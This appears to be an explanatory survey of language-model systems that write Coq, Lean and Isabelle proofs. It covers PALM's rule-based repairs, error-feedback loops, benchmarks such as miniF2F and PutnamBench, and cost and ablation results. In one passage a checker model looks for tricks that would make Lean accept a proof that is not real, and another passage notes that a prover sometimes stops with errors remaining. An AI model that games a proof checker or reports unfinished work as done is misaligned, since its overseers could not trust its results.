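# Language-model agents that prove theorems: repairing errors, reusing lemmas and splitting proofs into subgoals

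## How a language model and a proof assistant work together

In automated theorem proving with language models, a language model writes mathematical proofs and a second program, a proof assistant, checks them. People state theorems in the proof assistant's formal language, and the program accepts a proof only if every step is valid. The best-known proof assistants are Coq (now called Rocq), Lean and Isabelle. Mathematicians have used them to confirm results such as the four colour theorem, and engineers use them to prove that software meets its specification.

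Writing proofs for a proof assistant is slow. *Proof Automation with Large Language Models* (Lu, Delaware and Zhang, 2024) reports that the Coq proofs for CompCert, a verified C compiler, run to 100,000 lines and took six person-years. A language model produces such text in seconds, but much of it is wrong. Systems that use language models to write proofs differ mostly in what they do when the proof assistant rejects an attempt. Some repair the attempt or look up facts that it lacked. Others split the theorem into smaller ones, or keep the lemmas they have proved for later problems. All of them depend on the same exchange between model and proof assistant, which a very small theorem can illustrate.

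### One proof, tactic by tactic

Lu and colleagues use the theorem that the order of addition does not matter for natural numbers. In Coq it reads as follows, where `nat` is the type of natural numbers and `S n` means n + 1:

```
Theorem add_comm : forall n m : nat, n + m = m + n.
Proof.
  intros n m.
  induction n.
  - auto.
  - simpl.
    rewrite IHn.
    apply plus_n_Sm.
Qed.
```

Each line between `Proof` and `Qed` is a tactic, a command that solves a goal or turns it into simpler subgoals. A goal is a statement that still needs a proof, together with the assumptions available for proving it. Coq displays the remaining goals after every tactic. The dashes mark where the proof of each subgoal begins.

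| Tactic | What it does | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | | `forall n m : nat, n + m = m + n` |
| `intros n m` | Fixes two arbitrary numbers | `n + m = m + n` |
| `induction n` | Splits the goal into the case 0 and the step from n to n + 1 | `0 + m = m + 0`, and `S n + m = m + S n` with the new assumption `IHn : n + m = m + n` |
| `auto` | Solves the first subgoal by a simple built-in search | `S n + m = m + S n` |
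| `simpl` | Evaluates the plus sign as far as it can | `S (n + m) = m + S n` |
| `rewrite IHn` | Replaces `n + m` by `m + n`, as the assumption allows | `S (m + n) = m + S n` |
| `apply plus_n_Sm` | Uses a library theorem that has exactly this form | Nothing |

The last tactic depends on a premise, which is a proved lemma or a definition that a proof may use. Here the premise is `plus_n_Sm`, a theorem in Coq's standard library stating that 1 + (n + m) = n + (1 + m). Writing this line required knowing that the theorem existed and what it was called.

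An author who did not know could write `admit` instead, a placeholder that makes Coq leave the goal unproved and carry on with the rest of the script. Lean's version is `sorry`. Coq will not accept `Qed` after an `admit`, so the theorem remains unproved, but the author now knows that one equation is missing and everything else holds. *Cobblestone* (Kasibatla, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) automatically inserts `admit` where a generated proof breaks, to find out which parts around the break are sound.

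A hammer could also have finished the proof. A hammer is a tactic that translates the goal and a selection of possibly useful premises into a simpler logic, passes them to external automatic provers, and converts any proof they find into one that the proof assistant can check. Coq has CoqHammer and Isabelle has Sledgehammer. Lu and colleagues report that on `add_comm`, the `hammer` tactic solves both subgoals, whereas `auto` solves only the first. Hammers usually cannot do induction, so somebody still has to write `induction n`. Language models are often good at choosing such steps, and PALM, the repair system that Lu and colleagues built, is based on this division of labour.

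### Why an unreliable model can yield a reliable proof

At `Qed`, Coq's kernel, the small part of the program that users have to trust, makes the final check. Thompson, Saavedra and colleagues (2024) explain in *Rango* that a theorem in Coq is a type, and that proving it means constructing a term of that type, much as one writes a program that fits a given interface. The kernel checks this term, and tactics only help to build it. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Solvers to Research* that tactics may even be unvetted code, because acceptance depends on the kernel's check of what they produce.

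The same holds for a language model. Suppose it writes `apply IHn` directly after `simpl`. The assumption IHn is n + m = m + n, and the goal is S (n + m) = m + S n. These do not match, so Coq stops with an error. It also stops if the model cites a lemma that does not exist. A bad guess wastes some computing time but does not end up in the finished proof. The guarantee covers only the formal statement as written, which may not mean what its author intended.

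Automatic checking makes repeated guessing more useful. If one of a hundred Coq scripts is right, the proof assistant can find it by running them, whereas a mathematician would have to read through English proofs until the right one turned up. Kasibatla and colleagues therefore vary the prompt, including or omitting each of two elements, earlier theorems and a request to reason first, so that the proof assistant has a wider variety of attempts to check.

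The arithmetic is simple. If a model has probability p of writing a valid proof of some theorem in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.05, k = 32 independent attempts have about a 0.81 chance of producing at least one proof. Researchers call the share of problems solved within 32 attempts pass@32. *MechGeo* (2026) gives a typical protocol. The model generates 32 completions with no information shared between them, and a problem counts as solved if Lean accepts at least one that leaves the statement unchanged and uses only permitted axioms.

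The formula applies to one theorem at a time, and p varies widely between theorems. On a set of competition problems, the model Goedel-Prover-V2-8B solves 84.6% with the smallest number of samples listed in *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) and 90.2% with 8,192. If every problem had the same p, tripling the smallest number of samples would have been enough to pass 99%. The actual gain is much smaller, so p must be close to zero for most of the unsolved problems, and solving those requires something other than more samples of the same kind.

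### Whole proofs and single tactics

A system can consult the proof assistant once per proof or once per tactic. In whole-proof generation, the model receives the theorem, perhaps with some definitions and lemmas, and writes the complete script before anything runs. To prove `add_comm`, it must write `rewrite IHn` without seeing the goal that `simpl` leaves, S (n + m) = m + S n, so it has to predict that goal. This is easy for a textbook theorem but harder in a software project with hundreds of its own definitions. A single wrong prediction makes the script fail, even when the plan was right. Coq halts at the first error, so a plain run doesn't check the later lines.

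In tactic-by-tactic search, the model does not have to predict how a tactic will change the goal, because it sees the new goal before proposing the next tactic. Thompson and colleagues' Rango uses the simplest form of this search. It samples a tactic from the model and Coq runs it, which leaves the proof complete, invalid or incomplete. Rango keeps adding tactics while the proof is incomplete and starts again from the theorem if it becomes invalid, until it succeeds or time runs out. More elaborate searches keep many partial proofs and use a second learned score to decide which to extend.

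With this approach, a tactic can be valid and still fail to advance the proof. For example, `destruct n` splits `add_comm` into the same two cases as `induction n` but does not supply the assumption `IHn`. Coq accepts the tactic without an error. The first case can be proved as before, but the second has the same goal as before, `S n + m = m + S n`, without the assumption needed to prove it. The number of possible paths also grows quickly. With eight candidate tactics at every step, there are 262,144 possible sequences of six tactics. Kasibatla and colleagues similarly describe the weakness as a search guided by the local state without regard to any overall plan.

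Whether step-by-step or whole-proof generation does better depends heavily on the underlying model. Kripner and Straka (2026), in *NanoProof*, trained a step-by-step prover for Lean from scratch with openly available resources. It solves 50.8% of the miniF2F test problems (school competition mathematics) in up to 16 attempts, with roughly a ninetieth of the compute of HyperTree Proof Search, an earlier step-by-step prover. Whole-proof models score above 90% on the same set, but they start from much larger pretrained language models and use far more samples, so the gap does not show which method is better.

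Many recent systems fall between the two. *Goedel-Architect* (Chung, Cai and colleagues, 2026) calls provers "agentic" when one model alternates between reasoning, searching the library and calling the Lean compiler. Such a model can write twenty lines at once, read the errors and open goals, and rewrite three of those lines.

### What the benchmarks contain

Five collections of theorems supply most of the success rates in this field.

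| Benchmark | Proof assistant | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| CoqGym | Coq | Theorems from open-source projects on GitHub; Lu and colleagues tested on 10,842 of them |
| CoqStoq | Coq | 196,929 theorems from 2,226 GitHub repositories; 10,396 of them, from 12 projects, form the test set |
| LeanDojo Benchmark | Lean | Theorems from mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, with the goals and tactics of their existing proofs |
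| miniF2F | Lean and Metamath, partly Isabelle and HOL Light | 488 problems, mainly from school competitions up to the International Mathematical Olympiad; 244 form the test set |
| PutnamBench | Lean, Isabelle, Coq | Problems from the Putnam competition for North American undergraduates: 672 in Lean, 640 in Isabelle, 412 in Coq |

CoqStoq's test set includes every CoqGym project that still compiles under Coq 8.18. It also includes CompCert and some projects whose maintainers have committed to their upkeep.

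A system's score on one of these sets is a poor guide to its score on another. A system proving a lemma from a software project can use the project's earlier lemmas, and sometimes one of their proofs needs only small changes. A Putnam problem comes with no such earlier work, and the hard part may be finding a single idea. In the comparison that Chung and colleagues compile, Goedel-Prover-V2 solves 92.6% of miniF2F and 13.0% of PutnamBench. It had 1,024 attempts per problem on miniF2F and 184 on PutnamBench, but that difference explains little of the gap of about 80 points. Scores also depend on the proof assistant, since each has its own library and automation. A goal that one tactic closes in Isabelle may take a page in Coq.

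Even two success rates on the same benchmark may measure different things. For a model that simply writes whole proofs, pass@1 means one proof script per problem, with no revisions. Chung and colleagues also report their 75.6% on PutnamBench as pass@1, but their system starts with one plan per problem and can revise it up to sixteen times. The unrevised plans solved 200 problems, and the revisions brought the total to 508.

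The task can differ too. About 60% of Putnam problems require an answer as well as a proof, according to *PutnamBench* (Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues, 2024). The benchmark keeps the answer separate from the problem statement, so a system may be given the answer or have to find it, which can be most of the work of solving the problem. miniF2F exists in several versions because later groups corrected faulty statements in the original.

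### Where miniF2F and PutnamBench stand in late 2026

Provers have now solved every problem in both sets. Jiang and colleagues list an early miniF2F score of 29.2%, from September 2021. Seed-Prover, a system from ByteDance, solved 243 of the 244 test problems in July 2025, and Goedel-Architect solved all 244 in June 2026. Goedel-Architect solved 242 from the formal statement alone, and the last two after Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose model from Google, gave it a proof in ordinary language to follow.

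Progress was faster on PutnamBench, which was released in July 2024. Tsoukalas (2024) told the Lean community's discussion forum at the time that all the methods its creators had tried had together solved one of the 640 Lean problems. On 25 August 2026 the company Logical Intelligence announced that its system had solved all 672 problems in the enlarged Lean set. *Numina Fuse* (Asher, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the official leaderboard listed five systems with a full score by 30 September.

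Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026) reports that, to reach a full score, the company's system called the Lean checker an average of 2,538 times per problem, and 37,061 times on the worst one. The average proof took six hours and ran to 924 lines. The company first capped spending at $100 a problem, then raised the limit in stages for those still unsolved. The whole set cost $49,714. Goedel-Architect, in its version guided by ordinary-language proofs, had solved 597 problems for $986. Aleph Prover thus solved 75 more for about fifty times the money, but the two systems differ in too many ways to attribute all of the extra cost to those 75 problems. Aleph Prover also found that 28 of the formal statements did not match the English problems. The benchmark's maintainers accepted all 28 corrections, so earlier systems faced a slightly different test.

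Asher and colleagues call competition benchmarks saturated, and new benchmarks are already in use. *LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) introduced Lean-IMO-Bench, a set of Olympiad problems with short statements and long, non-routine proofs. FormalProofBench, also new, has 200 private problems at advanced undergraduate and graduate level.

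## Repairing a generated proof with fixed rules: PALM

Whereas Goedel-Architect can revise its plan for a problem up to sixteen times, PALM, which Lu and colleagues built in 2024, calls a language model only once, to generate a proof script. Fixed rules and CoqHammer then repair the script. This makes PALM inexpensive to run and a good case for studying how much of a success rate comes from the model and how much from the tools around it.

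### Where GPT-3.5's proofs went wrong

PALM's rules came from a study of failed proofs. Lu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write one proof script for each of 579 theorems from Verdi, a Coq project that verifies distributed systems. Coq reported an error in 520 of the scripts. The researchers recorded the first error in each and spent about 52 person-hours sorting these errors into seven types.

| Error | Count | Share | Repair in PALM |
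|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong theorem application: the theorem does not fit the goal | 258 | 49.6% | Premise augmentation |
| Invalid reference: the named theorem or assumption does not exist | 79 | 15.2% | Reference replacement |
| Incorrect rewrite: the expression to replace does not occur in the goal | 61 | 11.7% | Premise augmentation |
| Redundant introduction: the name is taken, or there is nothing to introduce | 56 | 10.8% | Renaming |
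| Tactic misuse: for example, induction on something that does not allow it | 44 | 8.5% | Premise augmentation, if a theorem is involved |
| Bullet misuse: a wrong symbol, or a move to the next subgoal too early | 19 | 3.7% | Bullet transformation |
| Miscellaneous | 3 | 0.6% | None |

The most common error can be very small. If H is the assumption m = n and the goal is n = m, Coq rejects `apply H` with the message "Unable to unify 'm=n' with 'n=m'", even though a mathematician would treat the two equations as the same. The model has picked the right fact and only needed to reverse the equation first.

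Lu and colleagues concluded that GPT-3.5 often gets the overall structure of a proof right, such as where to use induction, but fails on the details inside the subgoals. The table doesn't measure this directly because it counts only the first error in each script. A script with a hopeless plan can therefore be counted in the same row as one with a good plan and one wrong name.

In a more recent count, for a newer model and a different proof assistant, the most common error was different. *VeriSoftBench* (2026), a benchmark of Lean proofs from whole software repositories, classifies Gemini-3-Pro's failures by the first compiler message. About 49% were unknown identifiers, and between 11% and 15% were type mismatches, depending on how much of the repository the model saw. These figures don't show that newer models invent names more often than GPT-3.5 did, because they cover only theorems that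 Gemini failed to prove even with a repair stage, which excludes many of the easier errors.

### One script, four repairs and a way back

Before calling the model, PALM searches the available theorems and definitions for premises that resemble the theorem to be proved, and adds them to the prompt along with two worked examples. The prompt also includes an instruction to mark each subgoal with a bullet. PALM later uses these bullets to determine which part of a broken proof to throw away.

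Coq then runs the script one tactic at a time. When a tactic fails, PALM looks at the error message and chooses a repair.

Reference replacement deals with names that do not exist. PALM collects the retrieved premises and the current assumptions, ranks them by how closely their names resemble the wrong one, and tries them in turn until Coq accepts the tactic. In one case, the model wrote `apply in_remove_all`, and PALM replaced it with `apply in_remove_all_preserve`, which solved the goal.

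PALM repairs errors in `intros`, the tactic that names variables and assumptions. If the model writes `intros H` and H already exists, PALM changes it to `intros H'`. If there is nothing to introduce, PALM deletes the tactic.

Bullet transformation replaces a wrong bullet with the expected one, which PALM takes from Coq's error message. If the script has moved on from an unfinished subgoal, changing the bullet does not help, so PALM goes straight to backtracking.

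PALM uses premise augmentation when the model has used an existing theorem incorrectly. It keeps the theorem and passes it to `qsimpl`, a CoqHammer tactic that runs a symbolic search for a way to simplify the goal with it. For example, a failed `apply Zlt_le_succ` becomes `qsimpl use: Zlt_le_succ`.

PALM treats a repair as successful if Coq accepts the new tactic. But an accepted tactic can still fail to advance the proof, as `destruct n` did in the proof of `add_comm`, so a repair may remove the error and leave an unprovable goal.

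If no repair works, PALM backtracks:

1. It gives the current goal to CoqHammer, with a limit of ten seconds. If CoqHammer proves the goal, PALM inserts that proof and continues with the rest of the script.
2. If CoqHammer fails, PALM undoes the last tactic and tries CoqHammer on the earlier goal.
3. If PALM has undone everything back to a bullet, CoqHammer cannot prove this subgoal. PALM then removes the tactic that created the subgoal, together with all the other subgoals from the same tactic, and tries CoqHammer on the goal that stood before it.
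4. If no tactics remain, the attempt has failed.

The third step can discard finished work. In a proof by induction, PALM may have already proved the base case, but that proof is useless if the inductive step fails. Backtracking can remove a bad induction but can't replace it with a different one, because it only shortens the model's plan.

### From a faulty script to an accepted proof

Lu and colleagues illustrate the procedure with the theorem `sqr_le`, which states that a ≤ a · a for every integer a. GPT-3.5's script begins with `intros` and `destruct a`. In Coq an integer is either zero, a positive number or a negative number, so `destruct a` produces three subgoals. The script tackles them as follows:

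| Subgoal | What GPT-3.5 wrote |
|---|---|
| a is zero | `reflexivity` |
| a is a positive number p | `induction p`, which splits this subgoal again |
| First part of the induction | `simpl`, followed by `ring` |
| Second part of the induction | `apply Z_le_dec` |
| Third part of the induction | `apply Z.le_refl` |
| a is negative | `apply Z.eq_le_incl` |

The first subgoal is 0 ≤ 0 · 0, and `reflexivity` proves it.

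The second subgoal is p ≤ p · p for a positive number p. The model tries induction on p, which creates three further subgoals because Coq builds positive numbers in binary, starting from 1 and applying 2p or 2p + 1. In the first, `simpl` runs without an error, but `ring` fails because it proves equations and this goal is an inequality. None of the four repairs applies, so PALM starts to backtrack. CoqHammer fails on the goal after `simpl`, and fails again once PALM has undone `simpl`. PALM then reaches the bullet that opens this part of the induction, so it removes `induction p` and all three of its subgoals, which restores the goal p ≤ p · p.

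CoqHammer proves this goal with three library theorems. Since p is greater than 0, it is at least 1, so p times p is at least p. The model had used induction, which replaced this goal with several harder ones.

The third subgoal concerns the negative numbers. The model's tactic is `apply Z.eq_le_incl`, which uses the theorem that x = y implies x ≤ y. Coq accepts it and replaces the inequality with the goal of proving that the two sides are equal. This new goal is false because a negative number never equals its own square. Coq reports an error only at `Qed`, because the goal is still open. PALM then backtracks and undoes the `apply`, and CoqHammer proves the original inequality.

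In the accepted proof, a CoqHammer tactic replaces each of the two failed parts. `chfcrush`, supplied with the theorems `Zlt_le_succ`, `Pos2Z.is_pos` and `Z.le_mul_diag_r`, proves the case for positive numbers, and `hfcrush` proves the case for negative numbers. Only the split into three cases and the trivial proof of the first remain from the model's work.

### How much CoqHammer contributes

Lu and colleagues tested PALM on 10,842 theorems from CoqGym, leaving out Verdi because they had used it to design the repairs. They tried four models, all from 2024 or earlier.

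| Model | Alone | With PALM |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 3.7% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 6.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 3.6% | 38.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.1% | 31.7% |

The PALM paper's Coq reimplementation of Draft, Sketch, and Prove, an earlier method that also combines a language model with a hammer but does not backtrack, proved 22.9% of the theorems. Passport and Proverbot9001, which use smaller neural networks to predict single tactics, proved 14.4% and 17.1%. PALM with GPT-3.5 proved 1,270 theorems that none of these three systems could.

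The choice of model made little difference. PALM proved 4,614 theorems with GPT-4o and 4,377 with GPT-3.5, a difference of about two percentage points. (The paper reports 5.5% in absolute terms, which does not match its own counts.) With Llama-3-8B, PALM proved 3,433 theorems, though the model wrote only seven valid proofs by itself, so hardly any of these can be due to its skill at finishing proofs. At most, it supplied a useful opening, such as a case split or an induction, and CoqHammer completed the proof.

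Lu and colleagues also switched off one component at a time, with GPT-3.5 as the model.

| Component removed | Theorems proved | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.4% | |
| Reference replacement | 39.2% | 1.2 |
| Bullet transformation | 39.0% | 1.4 |
| Renaming | 38.5% | 1.9 |
| Retrieved premises in the prompt | 38.2% | 2.2 |
| Premise augmentation | 37.8% | 2.6 |
| Backtracking | 6.5% | 33.9 |

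Without backtracking, the four repairs raise the number of proved theorems from 402 to 702, and adding backtracking raises it to 4,377. The repairs may still matter more than the small losses from removing individual ones suggest, because backtracking can compensate for a missing repair by having CoqHammer try the goal instead. For example, premise augmentation addresses three error types that made up 70% of the errors in the Verdi study, yet removing it lowers the success rate by only 2.6 percentage points. Lu and colleagues did not test a version with backtracking and no repairs, which would show what the repairs add as a group.

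Lu and colleagues did not test CoqHammer by itself either, which makes PALM's 40.4% hard to judge. An earlier experiment allows a rough comparison. Yang and Deng (2019) introduced CoqGym in *Learning to Prove Theorems via Interacting with Proof Assistants* and ran CoqHammer on its 13,137 test theorems, from which Lu and colleagues drew theirs. CoqHammer proved 17.8% with its default limit of 20 seconds and 24.8% with ten minutes. PALM did much better with ten seconds per call, so the model's opening moves helped on these theorems. Even those from Llama-3-8B seem to have helped.

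The comparison gives a different result on newer projects. Kasibatla and colleagues ran PALM with GPT-4 once per theorem on four sets of 100 theorems, and ran CoqHammer alone on the same sets.

| Set | Subject | CoqHammer alone | One PALM run |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoqGym100 | Mixed projects | 30% | 34% |
| Wigderson100 | A graph-colouring algorithm | 27% | 16% |
| PnVRocqLib100 | Logic and other mathematics | 23% | 16% |
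| BB5100 | Busy-beaver values | 27% | 23% |

PALM is ahead only on CoqGym100, by a margin that could easily be chance. On the other three sets together it proves 55 theorems, against 77 for the hammer. (Fifteen runs of PALM do beat CoqHammer on all four sets.)

One possible reason is that GPT-4 may have recalled parts of the CoqGym proofs, since those projects were public before its training data ended and the other three appeared afterwards. But then GPT-4 alone should also do worse on the newer projects, and it did so on only one of the three. With 20 attempts per theorem, it proved 25% of CoqGym100, 19% of Wigderson100, 25% of PnVRocqLib100 and 31% of BB5100.

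PALM's algorithm makes the result more puzzling. When everything else fails, PALM cuts the proof script back until the goal left for CoqHammer usually differs from the theorem by little more than an `intros`. PALM should therefore prove nearly everything that CoqHammer proves alone, as long as CoqHammer runs under the same conditions.

PALM and the standalone hammer probably had different time limits. PALM normally allows CoqHammer ten seconds per call, while Kasibatla and colleagues gave the standalone hammer 20 seconds for the external provers and five more to turn their answer into a Coq proof. If PALM kept its usual limit in their runs, it would have missed proofs that took longer. The shorter limit is unlikely to explain the whole difference, though. In the original PALM experiments, 79.3% of the successful CoqHammer calls finished within five seconds, and in Yang and Deng's test, allowing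 thirty times as much time added only seven points.

CoqHammer's measured success rate also depends on the rest of the set-up. Zhang, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Planning to Hammer*, ran CoqHammer alone on CoqGym100 and Wigderson100 with a 30-second limit. They measured 19% and 22%, where Kasibatla and colleagues had measured 30% and 27%. The 11-point difference on CoqGym100 is as large as the widest gap between PALM and CoqHammer in the table, so these runs are not enough to conclude that GPT-4's scripts do harm.

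PALM helps less when the model is stronger. Zhang and colleagues also tested it with GPT-5.2, allowing each system ten minutes per theorem. PALM proved 48% of CoqGym100 and 39% of Wigderson100. GPT-5.2 alone, prompted to reason before writing a complete script, proved 45% and 31%. PALM therefore added three and eight percentage points, compared with the almost 37 it added to GPT-3.5's result in 2024. The theorems were different, but the gain is smaller mainly because GPT-5.2 often writes a script that needs no repair.

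CoqHammer can still help with proofs about code. Tu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Verification of Software Systems*, ran PALM with GPT-4.1 on 60 lemmas about functions in the Linux kernel. PALM proved 10, and all 10 proofs relied heavily on CoqHammer. Their own agent, AutoRocq, which chooses each tactic after querying Coq, proved 12 without a hammer and 18 when it could call CoqHammer after a failed tactic.

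### Which theorems PALM cannot prove

To find out why PALM fails, Lu and colleagues examined 100 randomly chosen theorems that it had not proved. In 58 cases, the retrieval step missed a premise the proof needed. In 14, a needed premise was in the prompt but the model did not use it. In 39, the script lacked a necessary tactic. Some theorems belong to more than one group.

CoqHammer also selects premises itself, but the proofs in the 58 cases still failed. Passing every retrieved premise to CoqHammer during backtracking could address the 14 ignored premises. Lu and colleagues decided against this because irrelevant premises slow CoqHammer down and can make it time out.

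A missing tactic is harder to repair, especially if it is `induction`. One theorem that PALM failed to prove is about a trace, a list of events in a distributed system. The human proof begins with induction on that list, but GPT-3.5 tried to apply an existing lemma instead. PALM could not fix this because none of its repairs can introduce an induction and CoqHammer does not perform one.

PALM does best on theorems with short proofs. The human proofs of the theorems it proved have a median length of four tactics, although 129 of them have 20 or more. PALM falls behind other systems on long statements from real code. Tu and colleagues generated 641 lemmas from C programs, about half of them with more than 100 terms (variables, operators and quantifiers). PALM proved about 65, the fewest of the six systems they compared, while AutoRocq proved 198. Tu and colleagues take this as a sign that writing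 the whole proof at once scales poorly as lemmas grow.

PALM's main advantage is its low cost. Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Proof Refinement with LLM-Guided Strategy Selection*, ran PALM with GPT-4o on 1,171 theorems from CoqStoq. It proved 35.4% of them at an average cost of 1.2 cents per theorem, which is low because PALM requests only one answer from the model. Its computing time is less impressive. In the original experiments, PALM averaged 33 seconds per successful proof but 106 seconds per theorem overall, since a failed attempt may call CoqHammer many times before it runs out of tactics to undo.

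At such prices, one can run PALM again and hope for a better script. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RAIN*, tried this with a recent model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, on 93 CoqStoq theorems. They ran PALM 20 times per theorem with 30 retrieved lemmas in the prompt, then 20 more times with 100 lemmas for each theorem still unproved. PALM proved 61 theorems, and the other 32 remained unproved after all 40 runs. Their own system, RAIN, lets the same model search the project, read Coq's errors and rewrite its script. It proved 84 with one run per theorem, though the budgets differ, because a single RAIN run can call the model many times and last up to half an hour. Zhou and colleagues argue that many failures come from the proof's overall approach, such as a badly chosen induction, and that changing names, bullets or single tactics cannot correct them.

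## Sending the error message back to the model

PALM's rules can replace a name or a tactic, but they cannot produce a new plan. A language model can, so most later systems use a repair loop, in which they give a model the rejected script and the proof assistant's error message and ask for a new script.

### One round of the loop

Most repair loops follow the same steps:

1. The model writes a proof script.
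2. The proof assistant runs it. If it accepts the proof, the loop ends.
3. The system extracts the position of the error, the message and the goals that were still open.
4. It adds these to a prompt with the theorem and the rejected script, and asks the model for a revision.
5. The revised script goes back to step 2.

The loop can also run on single tactics. In *An In-Context Learning Agent for Formal Theorem-Proving*, Thakur, Tsoukalas and colleagues (2023) show a short run of their system COPRA on the theorem that x · x is even if x is even. In Lean, the assumption `h` is `x % 2 = 0`, where `%` gives the remainder of a division, and the goal is `x * x % 2 = 0`.

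| Tactic from GPT-4 | Result in Lean |
|---|---|
| `rw h` | Error: the goal does not contain `x % 2` |
| `apply nat.mul_mod_right` | Error: the theorem does not match the goal |
| `rw nat.mul_mod` | New goal: `x % 2 * (x % 2) % 2 = 0` |
| `rw h` | Accepted: 0 replaces `x % 2` |

The first error message names the missing expression, `x % 2`. The third tactic produces that expression, so `rw h` now works.

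Systems differ in what they carry over from one round to the next. Keeping only the latest attempt and its errors takes the least compute. With a longer history, the model is less likely to repeat a mistake, but every prompt takes more compute, and very long prompts make models worse at following instructions. Some systems have the model keep short notes instead. If no proof succeeds, the loop stops when it reaches a limit on rounds, model calls, time or money.

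### From a trained repair model to general-purpose agents

In *Baldur* (2023), Emily First, Markus Rabe and colleagues trained a separate model to repair failed proofs. They started from Minerva, a Google language model for mathematics, and trained one copy to write whole Isabelle proofs. They ran this copy on its own training theorems and recorded each failed proof with Isabelle's error message. They then trained a second copy of Minerva to produce the human-written proof from the theorem, the failed proof and the message. In one failed proof, for example, the model began an induction over a set that might be infinite, and Isabelle reported "Unable to figure out induct rule" at line 1. Isabelle's message describes only the first error, which is usually in the opening lines, so the repair model got little practice with later mistakes.

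COPRA needs no training. It prompts GPT-4 during a depth-first search, which extends one partial proof as far as possible and goes back to an earlier point when it gets stuck. For each proof state, COPRA keeps a list of the tactics that failed there. The prompt contains this list, the steps so far and the latest error. COPRA also rejects a valid tactic if it leads back to goals from earlier in the proof without adding an assumption. This prevents loops such as rewriting an equation and then rewriting it back.

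In *Goedel-Prover-V2*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained a single model to reason at length before each answer, both when writing proofs and when correcting them. In the last stage of training, half the tasks were to write a complete proof and the other half were to correct a failed one. With 32 attempts per problem, two rounds of correction raised the larger version's score on miniF2F from 88.1% to 90.4%, and the number of PutnamBench problems it solved from 43 to 57. The corrections helped much less without Lean's error messages.

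Such training requires broken proofs, and most Lean datasets contain only correct ones. In *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback*, Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026) created 260,000 examples, each with a broken proof, Lean's messages, a correction and an explanation of the error. A small model (4 billion parameters) trained on these examples repaired more proofs in one try than the strongest open-source model in their comparison.

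In more recent systems, a general-purpose model runs the loop itself. Ax-Prover (Breen, Del Tredici and colleagues, 2025) first writes a plan in English. It turns each step into a Lean statement with the placeholder `sorry` as its proof, then replaces the placeholders one by one, checking the file as it goes. A separate verifier compiles the result, because the prover sometimes stops while errors remain. On 100 hard competition problems, Ax-Prover made about 101 tool calls per problem, including 37 edits, 31 requests for error messages, 8 requests for the current goal and 10 searches for theorems.

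Ax-Prover, using Claude Sonnet 4, solved 51% of 300 competition problems. The same model solved 5% when it wrote one proof per problem without tools. Ax-Prover could call the model up to 200 times per problem, so much of the gain may come from the extra computation.

*Numina-Lean-Agent* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave similar tools to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. With Claude Opus 4.5, the agent solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition, but feedback from Lean was not enough for most of them. It solved only four until it could call a tool in which Gemini 3 Pro writes, checks and revises a proof in ordinary language. With that tool it solved seven more, so the main obstacle in those seven was probably the mathematics rather than the Lean code. The last problem, A5, needed a further change.

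*Lea* (Patel, Arturi and colleagues, 2026) adapts this kind of agent for mathematicians who want to direct the work. In the paper's case study, a mathematician outlined a proof in a few messages and the agent wrote the complete Lean development, which needed substantive correction at one point.

| System | Carried into the next round | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Baldur | Failed proof and error message | One repair, two in a small trial |
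| COPRA | Steps so far, failed tactics at this state, latest error | 60 model calls or ten minutes |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | Failed proof, its reasoning and the errors | Two corrections |
| Ax-Prover | The Lean file with the proof so far | 200 model calls or 25 minutes; 400 calls on PutnamBench |
| Numina-Lean-Agent | The coding agent's working session | About $50 for most problems, about $1,000 for A5 |

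### What iteration, memory and search each add

These agents have so many parts that it is hard to tell from their scores how much any one part helps. Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, built a simple agent called AxProverBase and added its parts one at a time.

A model called the proposer writes a proof, and Lean compiles it. If Lean finds errors, the proposer receives them as feedback for the next round. If the script compiles but contains the placeholder `sorry`, the feedback lists the goal at each placeholder. The proposer's instructions encourage it to use placeholders. To prove n + 0 = n, for instance, it can write an induction with `sorry` in both cases and get the goal for each case before trying to prove either. Once a script compiles without placeholders, a second model checks that the theorem is unchanged and looks for tricks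 that could make Lean accept the code without a real proof. A memory component determines what information from earlier rounds the proposer receives.

Requena and colleagues tested the parts on 100 randomly chosen PutnamBench problems with Claude Opus 4.5. Without feedback, the model solved about 5% of the problems in 20 independent attempts. Iteration brought the largest improvement, even when the model saw only its latest attempt and the errors.

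Memory brought the next largest improvement. One version showed the model its last five attempts, and another had it update a page of notes after each failure. The notes led to 7% more proofs at a 20% lower total cost, and the results varied half as much between runs. Tools for searching Lean's library and the web helped the least.

To see why memory and search helped, Requena and colleagues classified the first error in every failed attempt. The full agent produced 53% fewer unknown-name errors and 26% fewer syntax errors than the version with only feedback. The number of attempts that failed because goals remained unproved hardly changed. The full agent therefore spent a larger share of its rounds on the proof itself rather than on getting Lean's names and syntax right.

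The choice of model matters much more inside the feedback loop than in independent attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro each solved about 5% of the problems in 20 independent attempts. As part of AxProverBase, the Claude models proved about three times as many theorems as the Gemini models. The Gemini models wasted many rounds trying to import library files that did not exist in the current version of Lean. Such imports caused 56% of the failed attempts with Gemini 3 Flash and 33% with Gemini 3 Pro, but about 1% or less with the two Claude models.

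AxProverBase solved 54.7% of the full PutnamBench with Claude Opus 4.5, a larger reasoning budget and up to 50 rounds. Ax-Prover, an earlier system from the same company, had solved 14% with more tools but a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. AxProverBase also proved 59% of LeanCat, a set of category theory theorems, while Claude Opus 4.5 alone had proved 12% in four attempts. Across these and three algebra benchmarks, AxProverBase cost an average of $12.60 per problem, including failures.

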